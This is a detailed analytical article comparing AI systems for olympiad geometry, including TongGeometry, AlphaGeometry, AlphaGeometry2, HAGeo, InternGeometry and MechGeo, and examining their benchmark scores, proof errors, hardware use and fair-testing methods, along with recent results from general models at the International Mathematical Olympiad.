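The step assumes that M, N and E are collinear, which the proof has not established. Duan and colleagues suggest that mistakes in AlphaGeometry's code may be responsible, but they do not say whether the points are collinear. If they are, and the engine had derived this but left it out of the printed proof, the repair might take only a line or two. Otherwise, the step's conclusion and anything that depends on it are unsupported.

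Duan and colleagues lower AlphaGeometry's score to 24 because of this error. By the same standard, its score on IMO-AG-50 would fall from 27 to 26. Lowering the scores is right when counting valid published proofs, and fair when comparing the program with contestants, whose marks depend on what they write.

But a faulty proof does not mean that AlphaGeometry cannot solve the problem. The theorem is true, and it is among the 30 problems that TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry2 are each credited with solving. AlphaGeometry might find a valid proof from the same added points or different ones if the code were corrected. By contrast, its search ended without any proof on the five problems it missed.

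With AlphaGeometry's score at 24, six problems were solved only by TongGeometry and none only by AlphaGeometry, and the p-value drops to 0.031, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. A similar error in one of TongGeometry's proofs, on a problem that AlphaGeometry had solved correctly, would make the split six to one and raise the p-value to 0.125. The result is weak evidence because it depends on a single proof, so it is important to check TongGeometry's proofs.

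### Who checked the proofs

Human experts examined only some of AlphaGeometry's proofs. Trinh and colleagues report expert evaluation of its solutions to problems from 2000 and 2015, which did not include the faulty 2020 proof. Trinh and Luong wrote that a computer had "checked and verified" every solution, but they did not name the program. If the check used AlphaGeometry's own engine, it could have repeated the engine's mistakes. Evan Chen, the US olympiad coach who evaluated a selection of the solutions, said that AlphaGeometry's proofs, unlike earlier AI proofs, did not need human checks, but the 2020 proof is a counterexample.

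A separate proof checker would be safer. AlphaProof, for example, writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AlphaGeometry has its own notation, and translating its proofs into Lean is difficult, as users of a Lean forum discussed in *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025). One participant first claimed that some of AlphaGeometry's rules were false, then conceded having misread the notation, but still objected that the engine determines the orientation of points from a computed diagram. A Lean proof would have to establish such facts from the premises.

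Sicca and colleagues wrote that the "very correctness" of AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 2 of 2009 depends on "a choice made at random by the software". Joseph Myers, one of the mathematicians who marked AlphaGeometry2's olympiad solution, quoted this finding in the forum discussion. The criticism is weaker than the one made of the 2020 proof, and Duan and colleagues did not deduct a point for it.

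AlphaGeometry2's proofs state such facts more explicitly. Chervonyi and colleagues added predicates for them, such as `sameclock`, which records that the corners of two triangles run in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. A reader can then see where the proof relies on the diagram. Chervonyi and colleagues also share solutions to 27 olympiad problems with their code.

In the TongGeometry preprint, Zhang and colleagues report only one expert check of the system's solutions, the gold medallist's review of Problem 4 of 2024, which is not in IMO-AG-30. They print no proofs for the 30 problems behind the headline score, and they report no expert check of those proofs or of the solutions to the 183 solved problems in MO-TG-225.

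Duan and colleagues could find the mistake in AlphaGeometry's proof only because its developers had published all their solutions. Nobody has reported an error in TongGeometry's proofs, and they may all be correct, but until somebody examines all 30 in the same way, comparing 24 with 30 would hold AlphaGeometry to a stricter standard. The fairer comparison for now is 25 with 30, since both are self-reported counts of solved problems.

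TongGeometry's developers also tested two chatbot models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Neither solved any of the 30 problems. Of the 225, GPT-4o solved two and o1-preview solved six. The marking was generous. When asked to prove a well-known result such as the Euler line theorem, the models often cited it instead of proving it, and the developers accepted these answers as correct.

### Who passed the average gold medallist first

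Three teams have claimed to be the first to beat the average gold medallist at olympiad geometry. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues made the claim first, in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), for a system that combined AlphaGeometry with an algebraic method. Zhang and colleagues made it for TongGeometry eight months later, and Chervonyi and colleagues for AlphaGeometry2 two months after that.

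| Date | Team | System | Score | Average gold medallist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Sinha and colleagues | AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 of 30 | 25.9 |
| December 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | TongGeometry | 30 of 30 | 25.9 |
| February 2025 | Chervonyi and colleagues | AlphaGeometry2 | 42 of 50 | 40.9 |

Sinha and colleagues were the first to pass the medallists' score of 25.9 on IMO-AG-30. They presented their combination of two programs as a method, so their result counts against the TongGeometry preprint's claim that TongGeometry is "the first method" to do so. One could object that the combination is really two systems, because it counts a problem as solved if either program solves it. The faulty 2020 proof doesn't overturn their claim. If Wu's method cannot solve that problem, the combined score falls to 26, which is still above 25.9, though by a meaningless margin.

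In a footnote, Chervonyi and colleagues reject Sinha and colleagues' claim because it covers only a subset of olympiad problems. The same objection applies to TongGeometry's 30 problems, which the same paper's results table lists without comment. If the test has to include all olympiad geometry since 2000, AlphaGeometry2 has the best case for being first. But its lead over the average gold medallist is only 1.1 problems and comes entirely from the original 30. On the 20 added problems, it solves 12, compared with 15.0 for the average gold medallist.

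AlphaGeometry2 may also have passed the gold medallists' average on the smaller benchmark, IMO-AG-30, before TongGeometry's preprint appeared. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that the system could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years. If the company counted problems as IMO-AG-50 does, eight or nine of the 50 were unsolved. Six of these could not be expressed in the system's language and are not in IMO-AG-30, so the system would have failed on at most three of the 30 problems and scored at least 27. This is only an inference, because the announcement gave no score for IMO-AG-30 and did not compare the 83% with gold medallists.

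The TongGeometry preprint appears to be the first report of a perfect score on IMO-AG-30. The claim that TongGeometry was the first to beat the medallists is weaker. The journal article, in a passage quoted in Peking University's repost, limits that claim to this benchmark, but doing so does not strengthen it, because Sinha and colleagues had already used the same 30 problems.

### The ten problems TongGeometry proposed

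Zhang and colleagues devised a scheme to score difficulty and suitability so that they could choose the ten competition proposals from billions of candidates. A 2023 olympiad gold medallist and a student member of China's national team then examined a batch by hand.

The proposal that the Beijing organisers used was the second of four problems in their exam and the only one in geometry. In an acute triangle ABC, the perpendiculars from A, B and C meet the opposite sides at D, E and F. The line through F parallel to AC meets BC at G. The circle through C, F and G has centre O and meets AC again at P, and the line through P parallel to DE meets AD at Q. Contestants had to prove that OD equals OQ. The organisers renamed the points but otherwise left TongGeometry's problem unchanged.

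The preprint describes the competition as a qualifier for the Chinese national team. The exam paper it reproduces is headed as a preliminary round for the Beijing region, so this was an early stage of a long selection process. The developers describe another of the four Beijing proposals as a known lemma about the centre of the nine-point circle.

In an email reproduced in the preprint, the organiser of the US Ersatz Math Olympiad said that two of the six proposals would go on the shortlist and that a decision on them would follow in about two months. The organiser had also heavily edited the wording of three proposals, including both shortlisted ones. The preprint doesn't report that either shortlisted problem reached the exam. Yet the published abstract by Zhang and colleagues describes three discoveries as "selected for regional mathematical olympiads" and as appearing in the Chinese exam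 and the American olympiad. On the evidence in the preprint, only the Beijing problem appeared in an exam.

AlphaGeometry solved three of the ten problems. TongGeometry had no comparable chance to fail, because its search had produced each problem together with a proof. This skews the test, even if unintentionally. Suppose two systems can each solve 60% of problems at a certain level, and their successes are independent. If the test uses ten problems that the first system has already solved, the first scores ten and the second scores about six. Choosing ten theorems from AlphaGeometry's training data would give AlphaGeometry the same advantage.

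The selection also favoured problems that are hard for AlphaGeometry. All ten came from a collection in which every problem needs an auxiliary construction, at least for TongGeometry's engine, whereas AlphaGeometry's engine solves almost half of IMO-AG-30 without one. One of the shortlisted problems is to find the condition two lines must satisfy for four points to lie on a circle. AlphaGeometry's language cannot express such a problem, so somebody would have had to supply the condition and restate the problem as a proof problem. The preprint does not explain how the developers handled this, or how much time and hardware AlphaGeometry had for the ten problems.

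## Solving time and hardware

The claim that TongGeometry takes "less than half the time" of its competitors comes from the newspaper story that Peking University reposted, not from the preprint. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues write that TongGeometry solved the IMO-AG-30 problems "in a maximum of 38 minutes", and that AlphaGeometry needed its larger hardware "to reduce solve time to under 90 minutes". The first figure is 42% of the second, but it is a measured time, whereas the 90 minutes is a limit that AlphaGeometry's developers set before working out how much hardware would meet it.

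### Where the 90 minutes comes from

Olympiad contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each on average. Trinh and colleagues studied AlphaGeometry under both time limits, but they did not time it on a machine with 246 cores. In their runs, each problem had four graphics cards, each with its own copy of the language model. All 30 problems shared a pool of 10,000 processor workers, so a problem that finished early freed its workers for the others.

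They recorded how long the deduction engine took on each problem and how fast the language model produced suggestions. From this they calculated how many processors each problem, run alone, would need to finish within each time limit. The most demanding problem AlphaGeometry solved presumably needed the full 246 processors, so the others would need fewer processors or less time. Trinh and Luong's announcement that AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems "within the standard Olympiad time limit" seems to rest on the same calculation.

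Comparing solving times means little without also comparing hardware, because adding processors can shorten the time. If the engine accounts for most of the computation and the work divides evenly among processors, AlphaGeometry could meet the 4.5-hour limit with 82 cores, or match TongGeometry's 38 minutes with about 583.

Trinh and colleagues report how much parallelism AlphaGeometry needs for each problem, but not how long it took. The TongGeometry preprint charts solving times, and the longest of the 30 was 38 minutes. Most were probably much shorter, because the engine solves 18 of the problems without any auxiliary construction. Even if every problem had taken 38 minutes, the set would have taken 19 hours.

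The comparison puts TongGeometry at a disadvantage in one respect, because its maximum solving time covers all 30 problems, including the five that AlphaGeometry failed to solve, while AlphaGeometry's figure presumably covers only the 25 it solved.

### The two machines

| | TongGeometry | AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|---|
| Time per problem | 38 minutes (longest measured) | 90 minutes (limit) |
| Processors | 32 "CPU cores" (one Intel Core i9-13900KF) | 246 cores (calculated) |
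| Graphics cards | One Nvidia RTX 4090 | Four Nvidia V100s |
| Core-hours, worst case | 20.3 | 369 |
| Card-hours, worst case | 0.63 | 6 |

A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour, so 32 cores running for 38 minutes use 32 × 38/60, or 20.3 core-hours. On these figures, AlphaGeometry needs 18 times as many core-hours as TongGeometry and 9.5 times as many card-hours. The two systems therefore differ much more in hardware use than in solving time.

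Zhang and colleagues had good reason to use the 90-minute setting. To match AlphaGeometry's computing power, Trinh and colleagues gave a rival method 250 workers for 90 minutes, or 375 worker-hours. They evidently considered this a fair measure of what AlphaGeometry needs.

The units are not strictly comparable. The i9-13900KF has 24 physical cores, eight fast and 16 slower, which together run 32 threads (separate streams of instructions), so the preprint's "32 CPU cores" appear to be threads. Two threads on one core share its circuits and do less work than two cores would. Counting physical cores lowers TongGeometry's worst case to 15.2 core-hours and raises the ratio to 24. For AlphaGeometry, Trinh and colleagues count "workers" (running copies of the engine) and do not state whether each had its own physical core.

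Nvidia introduced the V100 in 2017 for data centres and the RTX 4090 in 2022 for consumers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 has a peak speed of about 15 trillion operations per second and the RTX 4090 about 83 trillion, so the single RTX 4090 is faster than the four V100s combined. But the four V100s can together read memory much faster, at about 900 gigabytes per second each, compared with about 1,000 for the RTX 4090. Language models often produce text only as fast as the card can read their parameters from memory, so either comparison could be the relevant one.

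### Why the ratios do not measure efficiency

Much of the difference in core-hours could come from the engines, since a faster engine uses fewer core-hours even if the language model's suggestions are no better. Duan and colleagues timed AlphaGeometry's engine and their own on the same machine. AlphaGeometry's averaged 42.77 seconds and theirs averaged 1.75 seconds. If AlphaGeometry could use an engine 24 times as fast, and the engine accounts for nearly all its processor time, its 369 core-hours would shrink to about 15, which is less than TongGeometry's 20.

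A fast engine helps anyone solving problems on a desktop computer, but the ratio of 18 can't show that TongGeometry searches more cleverly. The preprint does not report how many constructions each system tries before it finds a proof, which would be more direct evidence.

Card-hours have a similar problem. AlphaGeometry's language model is small, but the preprint does not give the size of either of TongGeometry's two models. A larger model needs more computation for each suggestion but may need fewer suggestions. An hour on the RTX 4090 could therefore produce many suggestions that each need little computation, or a few that each need a lot.

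### AlphaGeometry on a smaller machine

The next table uses published figures to roughly estimate how AlphaGeometry would perform on TongGeometry's machine. For each version of the search that Trinh and colleagues tested, it multiplies the maximum number of engine runs by the 42.77 seconds per run that Duan and colleagues measured. The estimate assumes that each run occupies one core and that the graphics card doesn't slow the search.

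| AlphaGeometry's search | Engine runs, at most | Core-hours | Time on 32 cores | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 1 | 0.01 | 43 seconds | 14 |
| Shallow (two rounds) | 1,056 | 12.5 | 24 minutes | 21 |
| Narrow (beam size of 8) | 3,872 | 46 | 86 minutes | 21 |
| Full | 230,432 | 2,738 | 3.6 days | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's narrow search just fits into 90 minutes on 32 cores, so AlphaGeometry might solve about 21 problems on that machine, compared with TongGeometry's 30. TongGeometry's lead would then be nine problems instead of five, so the usual comparison of 30 with 25 may understate its advantage on modest hardware.

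The estimate could easily be off by a few problems. Engine times vary widely between problems. Because the search stops as soon as it finds a proof, many problems would need far fewer runs than the maximum. The 32 threads are also slower than 32 full cores.

The table also shows that 246 cores could not complete the full search in 90 minutes. They would finish about 31,000 engine runs, enough for three complete rounds and most of a fourth. This supports interpreting the calculation as the time to reach a solution, not the time to exhaust the search. Alternatively, Google DeepMind's internal engine may have been faster than the one Duan and colleagues timed, because the public version leaves out some speed optimisations.

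AG4Masses, an independent hobby project, adapts AlphaGeometry's public code for home computers. On a free online service with two Nvidia T4 cards and four virtual processors, it works through about 200 figures an hour for a typical problem. Each figure therefore takes 72 seconds of processor time, the same order of magnitude as the 42.77 seconds. At that rate, it would try about 300 figures in 90 minutes, and the full search could take 48 days.

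A small machine can solve a problem when a good suggestion comes early. The project's developer reports solving a problem about a square in 13 minutes with roughly one processor and no graphics card, because AlphaGeometry's third suggestion worked. Other problems remained unsolved after 7,500 to 9,500 figures. The project's solved problems include Problem 4 of 2024, which TongGeometry's developers showcased, but its notes don't give the time or hardware for that solution.

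A university group could afford to run the full AlphaGeometry search on rented hardware, although TongGeometry would still be cheaper and more convenient. Zhang and colleagues call AlphaGeometry's hardware "inaccessible to most users", and the developer of AG4Masses makes the same complaint, which is true of owning such a machine. The AG4Masses notes price a rented cloud machine with 16 virtual processors at about $0.80 an hour. At that rate, 369 processor-hours per problem cost about $18, and six hours of V100 time would be extra.

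### Hardware that the papers leave out

The missing hardware details for AlphaGeometry's run on MO-TG-225 matter because that benchmark is the strongest evidence for TongGeometry's lead. In its 90 minutes per problem, AlphaGeometry could complete about 31,000 engine runs on 246 cores but only about 4,000 on 32 cores.

AlphaGeometry's public code lacks the parts that spread the search over many processors and graphics cards. Google DeepMind removed them because they depended on its internal systems. AG4Masses added support for several processors. Unless the Beijing team added similar support, AlphaGeometry may have tried only a few hundred figures per problem on MO-TG-225. A single core would complete about 126 engine runs in 90 minutes.

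The TongGeometry team had access to enough CPU cores to run AlphaGeometry with its full allowance. AlphaGeometry's engine left 151 of the 225 problems unsolved, and allowing the full 369 core-hours for each comes to about 56,000 core-hours. The 10,368 cores that generated TongGeometry's training data could supply that in under six hours, although the search would also need up to 906 hours of V100 time. It is unknown whether the team used such a setup for AlphaGeometry.

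Less is known about AlphaGeometry2's hardware. Chervonyi and colleagues ran its language models on TPUv4s, Google's AI chips. They used several copies of each model, and the number of chips depended on the model's size. A shared pool of processors ran the engine. They give neither the number of chips nor the size of the pool, so the amount of computing AlphaGeometry2 used in the 19 seconds it needed for Problem 4 of 2024 could be modest or enormous. Outsiders can't easily find out because the team does not provide the code for the full search, which relies on Google's internal infrastructure.

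The engine may account for only a small share of the solving time. A single search tree, which solved 38 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, makes at most 9,248 attempts at its best setting. If each engine run takes about 0.14 seconds, as Chervonyi and colleagues' timings suggest, running them one after another on the 64-core test machine would take about 21 minutes. The language model might also fit on a consumer graphics card. The largest model in the team's chart of training progress has 3.3 billion parameters, which take up about 7 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory.

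A reduced AlphaGeometry2 could plausibly run on TongGeometry's machine, but the paper reports no such run. The full system, with several search trees and models, would need more hardware. TongGeometry's hardware advantage is so far established only over the first AlphaGeometry.

### What a fair test would look like

Duan and colleagues took some steps to make the comparison fair. They timed AlphaGeometry's engine and their own on the same machine, and they converted a new set of 409 olympiad problems into AlphaGeometry's notation so that both programs could attempt them.

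A test of TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry should run both full systems on the same machine with the same time limit, each with search settings that suit it. By the estimate above, AlphaGeometry's usual beam size of 512 would run out of time in its third round on TongGeometry's machine and never reach solutions that need four or more constructions, while a beam size of 8 would let it finish all 16 rounds. The testers would have to choose these settings using other problems, since tuning them on the test itself would inflate the scores.

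A fair comparison also requires problem translations that are equally helpful to both systems. Where AlphaGeometry's translation of a problem named a circle's centre, Duan and colleagues added it to their own version, so that both programs started with the same points.

The test also needs more and harder problems than IMO-AG-30 contains. Duan and colleagues assembled 409 problems with difficulty ratings from users of a Chinese mathematics platform. On the platform's scale from 1 to 7, their set averages 3.47 and IMO-AG-30 averages 2.85. The ratings would show the difficulty at which a weaker system starts to fail.

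A comparison should plot problems solved against computing time, because a single score doesn't show how quickly a system solves them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program solves 200 problems within one minute and 220 within 90 minutes, while another solves 120 and 260. Their longest solving times could be identical, but the first is better for a teacher who wants quick answers, and the second for a researcher who can leave it running overnight.

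TongGeometry's developers chart its solving times for the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. Sorting these times from shortest to longest gives a curve of the number of problems solved within any time limit up to 38 minutes. A comparison also needs a curve for AlphaGeometry from the same computer, which is missing. Chervonyi and colleagues plot AlphaGeometry2's score against beam size, search depth and number of suggestions, but these settings can't be converted into computing time without the speed of the language model and the number of chips.

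Testers should plot processor time and graphics-card time as separate curves, since some solvers use no graphics card. AlphaGeometry2 runs on chips that consumers cannot buy, so where identical hardware is not possible, testers could compare energy use or rental cost per problem. They should also repeat each run several times, because AlphaGeometry2 draws its suggestions partly at random and may solve a problem near the limit of its ability in one run but miss it in the next.

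## Other methods on the same problems

Several programs have solved many of the IMO-AG-30 problems without a trained model to suggest points, and one of them adds no points at all. Their scores indicate roughly how much of TongGeometry's and AlphaGeometry's success depends on learned suggestions.

### Wu's method

Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun published in 1978, assigns coordinates to the points in the figure and expresses the theorem as polynomials. A program then checks by algebra whether the goal follows from the hypotheses.

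The altitude theorem from the training-data example shows how this works. In triangle ABC, CH is perpendicular to AB and BH is perpendicular to AC. The goal is to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC. Put A at (0, 0), B at (b, 0), C at (c, d) and H at (x, y). Two lines are perpendicular when the product of their horizontal changes plus the product of their vertical changes is zero, which gives three polynomials:

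| Statement | Polynomial that must equal zero |
|---|---|
| CH is perpendicular to AB | h₁ = b(x − c) |
| BH is perpendicular to AC | h₂ = dy + c(x − b) |
| Goal: AH is perpendicular to BC | g = dy + (c − b)x |

The triangle is arbitrary, so b, c and d can take any values, while x and y depend on them. The program first arranges the hypotheses so that each introduces one new unknown. Here they already have that form, since h₁ contains x and h₂ adds y. It then removes the unknowns from the goal in reverse order:

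1. To remove y, it subtracts h₂ from g. This leaves (c − b)x − c(x − b), which simplifies to −b(x − c).
2. To remove x, it adds h₁. This leaves zero.

The remainder is zero because g = h₂ − h₁, so g is zero whenever both hypotheses hold. The earlier proof of this theorem needed the extra points D and E, but this one needs none.

In harder problems, the program often has to multiply the goal by a coefficient before it can cancel a term. The proof then doesn't cover figures in which that coefficient is zero. These are typically degenerate figures, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line, and the method lists them automatically.

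AlphaGeometry's developers had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues reran it on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and solved 15, although their software could not express four of the 30. The method solved 14 problems within five seconds each and the 15th in three minutes. On the rest, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes, because the method's polynomials can become very large.

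They then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, with a limit of five minutes per problem, and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. The combination solved 21 problems with no language model and no graphics card. The engine alone solves 14, so Wu's method added seven problems for which the engine needs an auxiliary construction. Whether a problem needs such a construction therefore depends partly on the method of proof.

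Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, bringing their combined total to 27. Sicca and colleagues list the five as the second half of Problem 1 of 2008, Problem 6 of 2008, Problem 6 of 2011, Problem 2 of 2019 and Problem 3 of 2021. Wu's method solved the second half of Problem 1 of 2008 and Problem 3 of 2021.

### Random points and a simple heuristic

Duan and colleagues tested adding points at random instead of using a language model to choose them. They ran their own DD+AR engine on a 64-core machine, without a neural network. Each attempt added up to six random points to the figure and then ran the engine, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. This method solved 25 of the 30 problems, which matches AlphaGeometry's published total, or exceeds it by one if AlphaGeometry's faulty 2020 proof is not counted.

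The developers limited each engine run to 60 seconds. If each run occupies one core, 4,096 runs take at most 64 minutes on this machine. AlphaGeometry's full search allows up to 230,432 attempts, about 56 times as many.

Their main method, HAGeo, is less random. It calculates the coordinates of possible new points and looks for coincidences. For example, if the altitudes of triangle ABC meet at H, the midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides. The midpoint of AH is defined without reference to that circle, so HAGeo treats the point as promising. It also looks for points where three or more lines or circles meet, and for reflections and feet of perpendiculars that land on an existing line. It then picks among these candidates at random, along with some arbitrary constructions.

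The coincidences come from measuring the diagram, so they suggest points, but the engine still has to find the proof. AlphaGeometry2's language model gets similar help from its list of facts that hold numerically.

HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems, and an IMO gold medallist checked its proofs. It solved at least three of the five that AlphaGeometry missed. One was Problem 6 of 2008, which TongGeometry solved only with its value model. HAGeo's proof adds two points, both feet of perpendiculars. The translation helped because it already includes the centres of three circles and many of the points where lines touch them. HAGeo also solved each geometry problem from the 2024 and 2025 olympiads within 20 seconds.

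AlphaGeometry's language model may still have been useful despite these results. Duan and colleagues' engine is faster and more capable than AlphaGeometry's, so it can prove more from a mediocre suggestion. AlphaGeometry's trained model also did far better than GPT-4 when both worked with the same engine. Duan and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would run the same engine once with AlphaGeometry's suggestions and once with random points.

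### Harder problems

The choice of points matters more on the 409 problems that Duan and colleagues collected. They started with over 2,000 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and managed to translate more than 1,000. They kept those with a difficulty rating and added about 50 from the Chinese platform that supplied the ratings. The next table shows how many problems each method solved and, for methods without a neural network, the number of attempts per problem.

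| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points (2,048) | HAGeo (2,048) | HAGeo (8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 (43.3%) | 204 (49.9%) | 263 (64.3%) | 287 (70.2%) |

Random points and HAGeo use the same engine, so comparing them shows the effect of how the points are chosen. HAGeo's heuristic raised the success rate from 79% to 88% on the easiest problems, from 55% to 78% on problems rated 3 to 4, and from 18% to 41% on those rated 4 to 5. Even with four times as many attempts, random points solved only 218 problems.

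Adding random points solved 83% of the problems in IMO-AG-30, which is easier on average than this set, and a similar 79% of the easiest group here. So the benchmark behind TongGeometry's headline score contains mostly problems on which good suggestions make the least difference.

AlphaGeometry scored its 43.3% on modest hardware. To fit its search into the time limit, Duan and colleagues reduced its beam size from 512 to 16 and its depth from 16 rounds to 8, but increased the suggestions per attempt from 32 to 64. They gave the other methods 2,048 attempts, which they considered roughly comparable to the number of engine runs in AlphaGeometry's search. But the 60-second limit on engine runs probably hurt AlphaGeometry more, because its engine is slower. Its full search on larger hardware would presumably have solved more problems.

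TongGeometry was not part of this test. On IMO-AG-30, its models helped solve all 12 problems that its engine had left unsolved, while random points helped solve ten of the 15 left by Duan and colleagues' engine. The difference is fairly small, and the engines also differ. Learned suggestions have more room to help on MO-TG-225, since TongGeometry's constructions led to proofs of 82 problems there. But Zhang and colleagues compare their policy model with adding no points and do not report a run with random points, so it is unclear how many of the 82 problems needed a trained model.

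### Seed-Geometry and the larger benchmark

Seed-Geometry, ByteDance's redesign of TongGeometry, is the closest available guide to how TongGeometry might do on IMO-AG-50. According to *Seed-Prover*, it solved 43 of the 50 problems, one more than AlphaGeometry2. Of 39 hard problems shortlisted for the olympiad, it solved 22 and AlphaGeometry2 solved 19, though AlphaGeometry2's developers had not tried it on all of them.

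Seed-Geometry's score does not apply to TongGeometry, because ByteDance changed the engine, language model, training data and search. Seed-Geometry's formal language is also richer. For instance, a single command can construct the point where two circles' outer common tangents meet, which would take several steps with ruler and compass.

Seed-Geometry's 43 credited solutions include Problem 1 of 2006, which is surprising because AlphaGeometry2's language cannot express the inequality to be proved. The problem is to show that AP is at least as long as AI, where I is the incentre of triangle ABC and P is a point inside the triangle that satisfies an angle condition. The translated problem may have included only the main geometric step, which is to prove that P lies on the circle through B, C and I. The inequality then follows fairly easily, because the centre of that circle lies on line AI.

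### An agent that works with a deduction engine

In AlphaGeometry and TongGeometry, the language model only suggests new points. It has a larger role in InternGeometry, which Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*. InternGeometry is an agent, so its model chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action.

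In each turn, the model reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a construction or proposes an intermediate fact for the engine to prove. In the altitude problem, for example, it could add D and E and then propose that A, D, H and E lie on one circle. The engine reports whether it succeeded and keeps everything it has proved. This continues for up to 200 turns, with older turns summarized so the model can keep track of what it has tried.

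InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50. When Zhao and colleagues stopped it from proposing intermediate facts, so that it could only add constructions, as AlphaGeometry's model does, it solved 35. Without the summaries of earlier turns, it solved only 20.

The developers first trained the model on 7,000 translated problems with solutions, after which it could solve 22 of the 50. They then trained it on 6,000 generated problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. A step earned a reward only if it was useful and the whole proof succeeded.

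The training program adjusted the difficulty to keep the model's success rate near one half, because the model learns little from problems that it nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average size of the learning signal is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.6 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. The final score was 44 with adjusted difficulty, 38 with the same problems in no particular order, and 24 with only hard problems.

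AlphaGeometry2 used about 300 million examples, some 23,000 times as many as InternGeometry. That ratio overstates the difference in training data, because InternGeometry's examples are much longer. Measured in tokens, AlphaGeometry2 trained on up to a trillion, about 500 times InternGeometry's 1.9 billion. InternGeometry also started from a general model with 32 billion parameters, already trained to reason about mathematics.

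Solving the problems also takes a lot of compute. The developers allowed 256 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. An average attempt produced 89,600 tokens, so 256 attempts would produce about 23 million.

InternGeometry solved every problem that AlphaGeometry2 did, plus Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues had attributed AlphaGeometry2's failure on those two partly to missing techniques such as inversion. InternGeometry solved the 2018 problem without inversion, by reflecting an added point in the sides of a quadrilateral and then comparing angles.

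The six problems that InternGeometry missed are the same six that AlphaGeometry2's language cannot express. IMO-AG-50 is therefore close to its limit as a test for this kind of system, and the difference between scores of 42, 43 and 44 is weak evidence of which system would do better on new problems.

### Algebra with computer-checked proofs

*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with computer algebra and uses Lean to check the result. The model plans the proof and divides it into smaller goals. When a goal reduces to polynomials, a computer algebra program helps by looking for multipliers that build the goal out of the hypotheses. In the altitude example, the multipliers are 1 for h₂ and −1 for h₁. Finding the multipliers can be difficult, but to check them Lean only has to multiply out and compare the two sides.

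Dividing the proof also reduces the memory use that limits Wu's method. For Problem 1 of 2008, the division replaced a system of 16 quadratic equations in 22 unknowns with eight smaller systems of at most ten unknowns each.

MechGeo also translates the problems, sometimes incorrectly. Of 43 past IMO geometry problems, it proved 29 as translated and found counterexamples to the other 14, which means those translated statements were false. For example, the translation of Problem 2 of 2007 didn't rule out a "parallelogram" whose four corners all lie on one line. After experts repaired the 14 statements, MechGeo proved them all.

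Human checking missed some of these errors. On a larger set of 200 translations by the same system, three experts accepted 157 as faithful by majority vote, and MechGeo then disproved 22 of those. AlphaGeometry and TongGeometry are less prone to this problem because they reason about one particular diagram, which is normally not degenerate.

### General models at the olympiad

Zhang and colleagues reported in December 2024 that GPT-4o and o1-preview, both less than a year old, had solved none of the 30 problems. That result was soon outdated. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Both solved the geometry problem, Problem 2, and missed only Problem 6. The IMO certified Google DeepMind's score, while former medallists graded OpenAI's solutions,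 according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, where Problem 2 was again about geometry, several systems reached 42 out of 42:

| System | Points | Who graded the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to RedNote |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | Announced by Huawei; official grading unconfirmed |
| Four models tested by an investor | 42 each | Unofficial |
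| Claude Fable 5 | All six problems solved | Another AI model, with a review by three past medallists |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Official IMO graders |

The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, and that the companies had a time limit for submitting solutions. Seven of the 666 contestants earned full marks. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that the developers of RedNote's entry built software around the model that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them.

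The investor was Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, who tried models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The result for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, comes from the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). Its graders gave no credit for a proof missing an essential step.

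Unofficial marks may be a little generous. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry, which received 30 points from the official graders, one above the gold medal threshold. The system's internal checks and a separate jury of three AI models both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6. The entry earned all seven points on the geometry problem.

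All the systems in the table earned perfect totals, so they all solved the geometry problem. MechGeo also proved it, in Lean, from the original wording. Unlike TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry, none of these systems needed a person to translate the problem into a formal geometry language.

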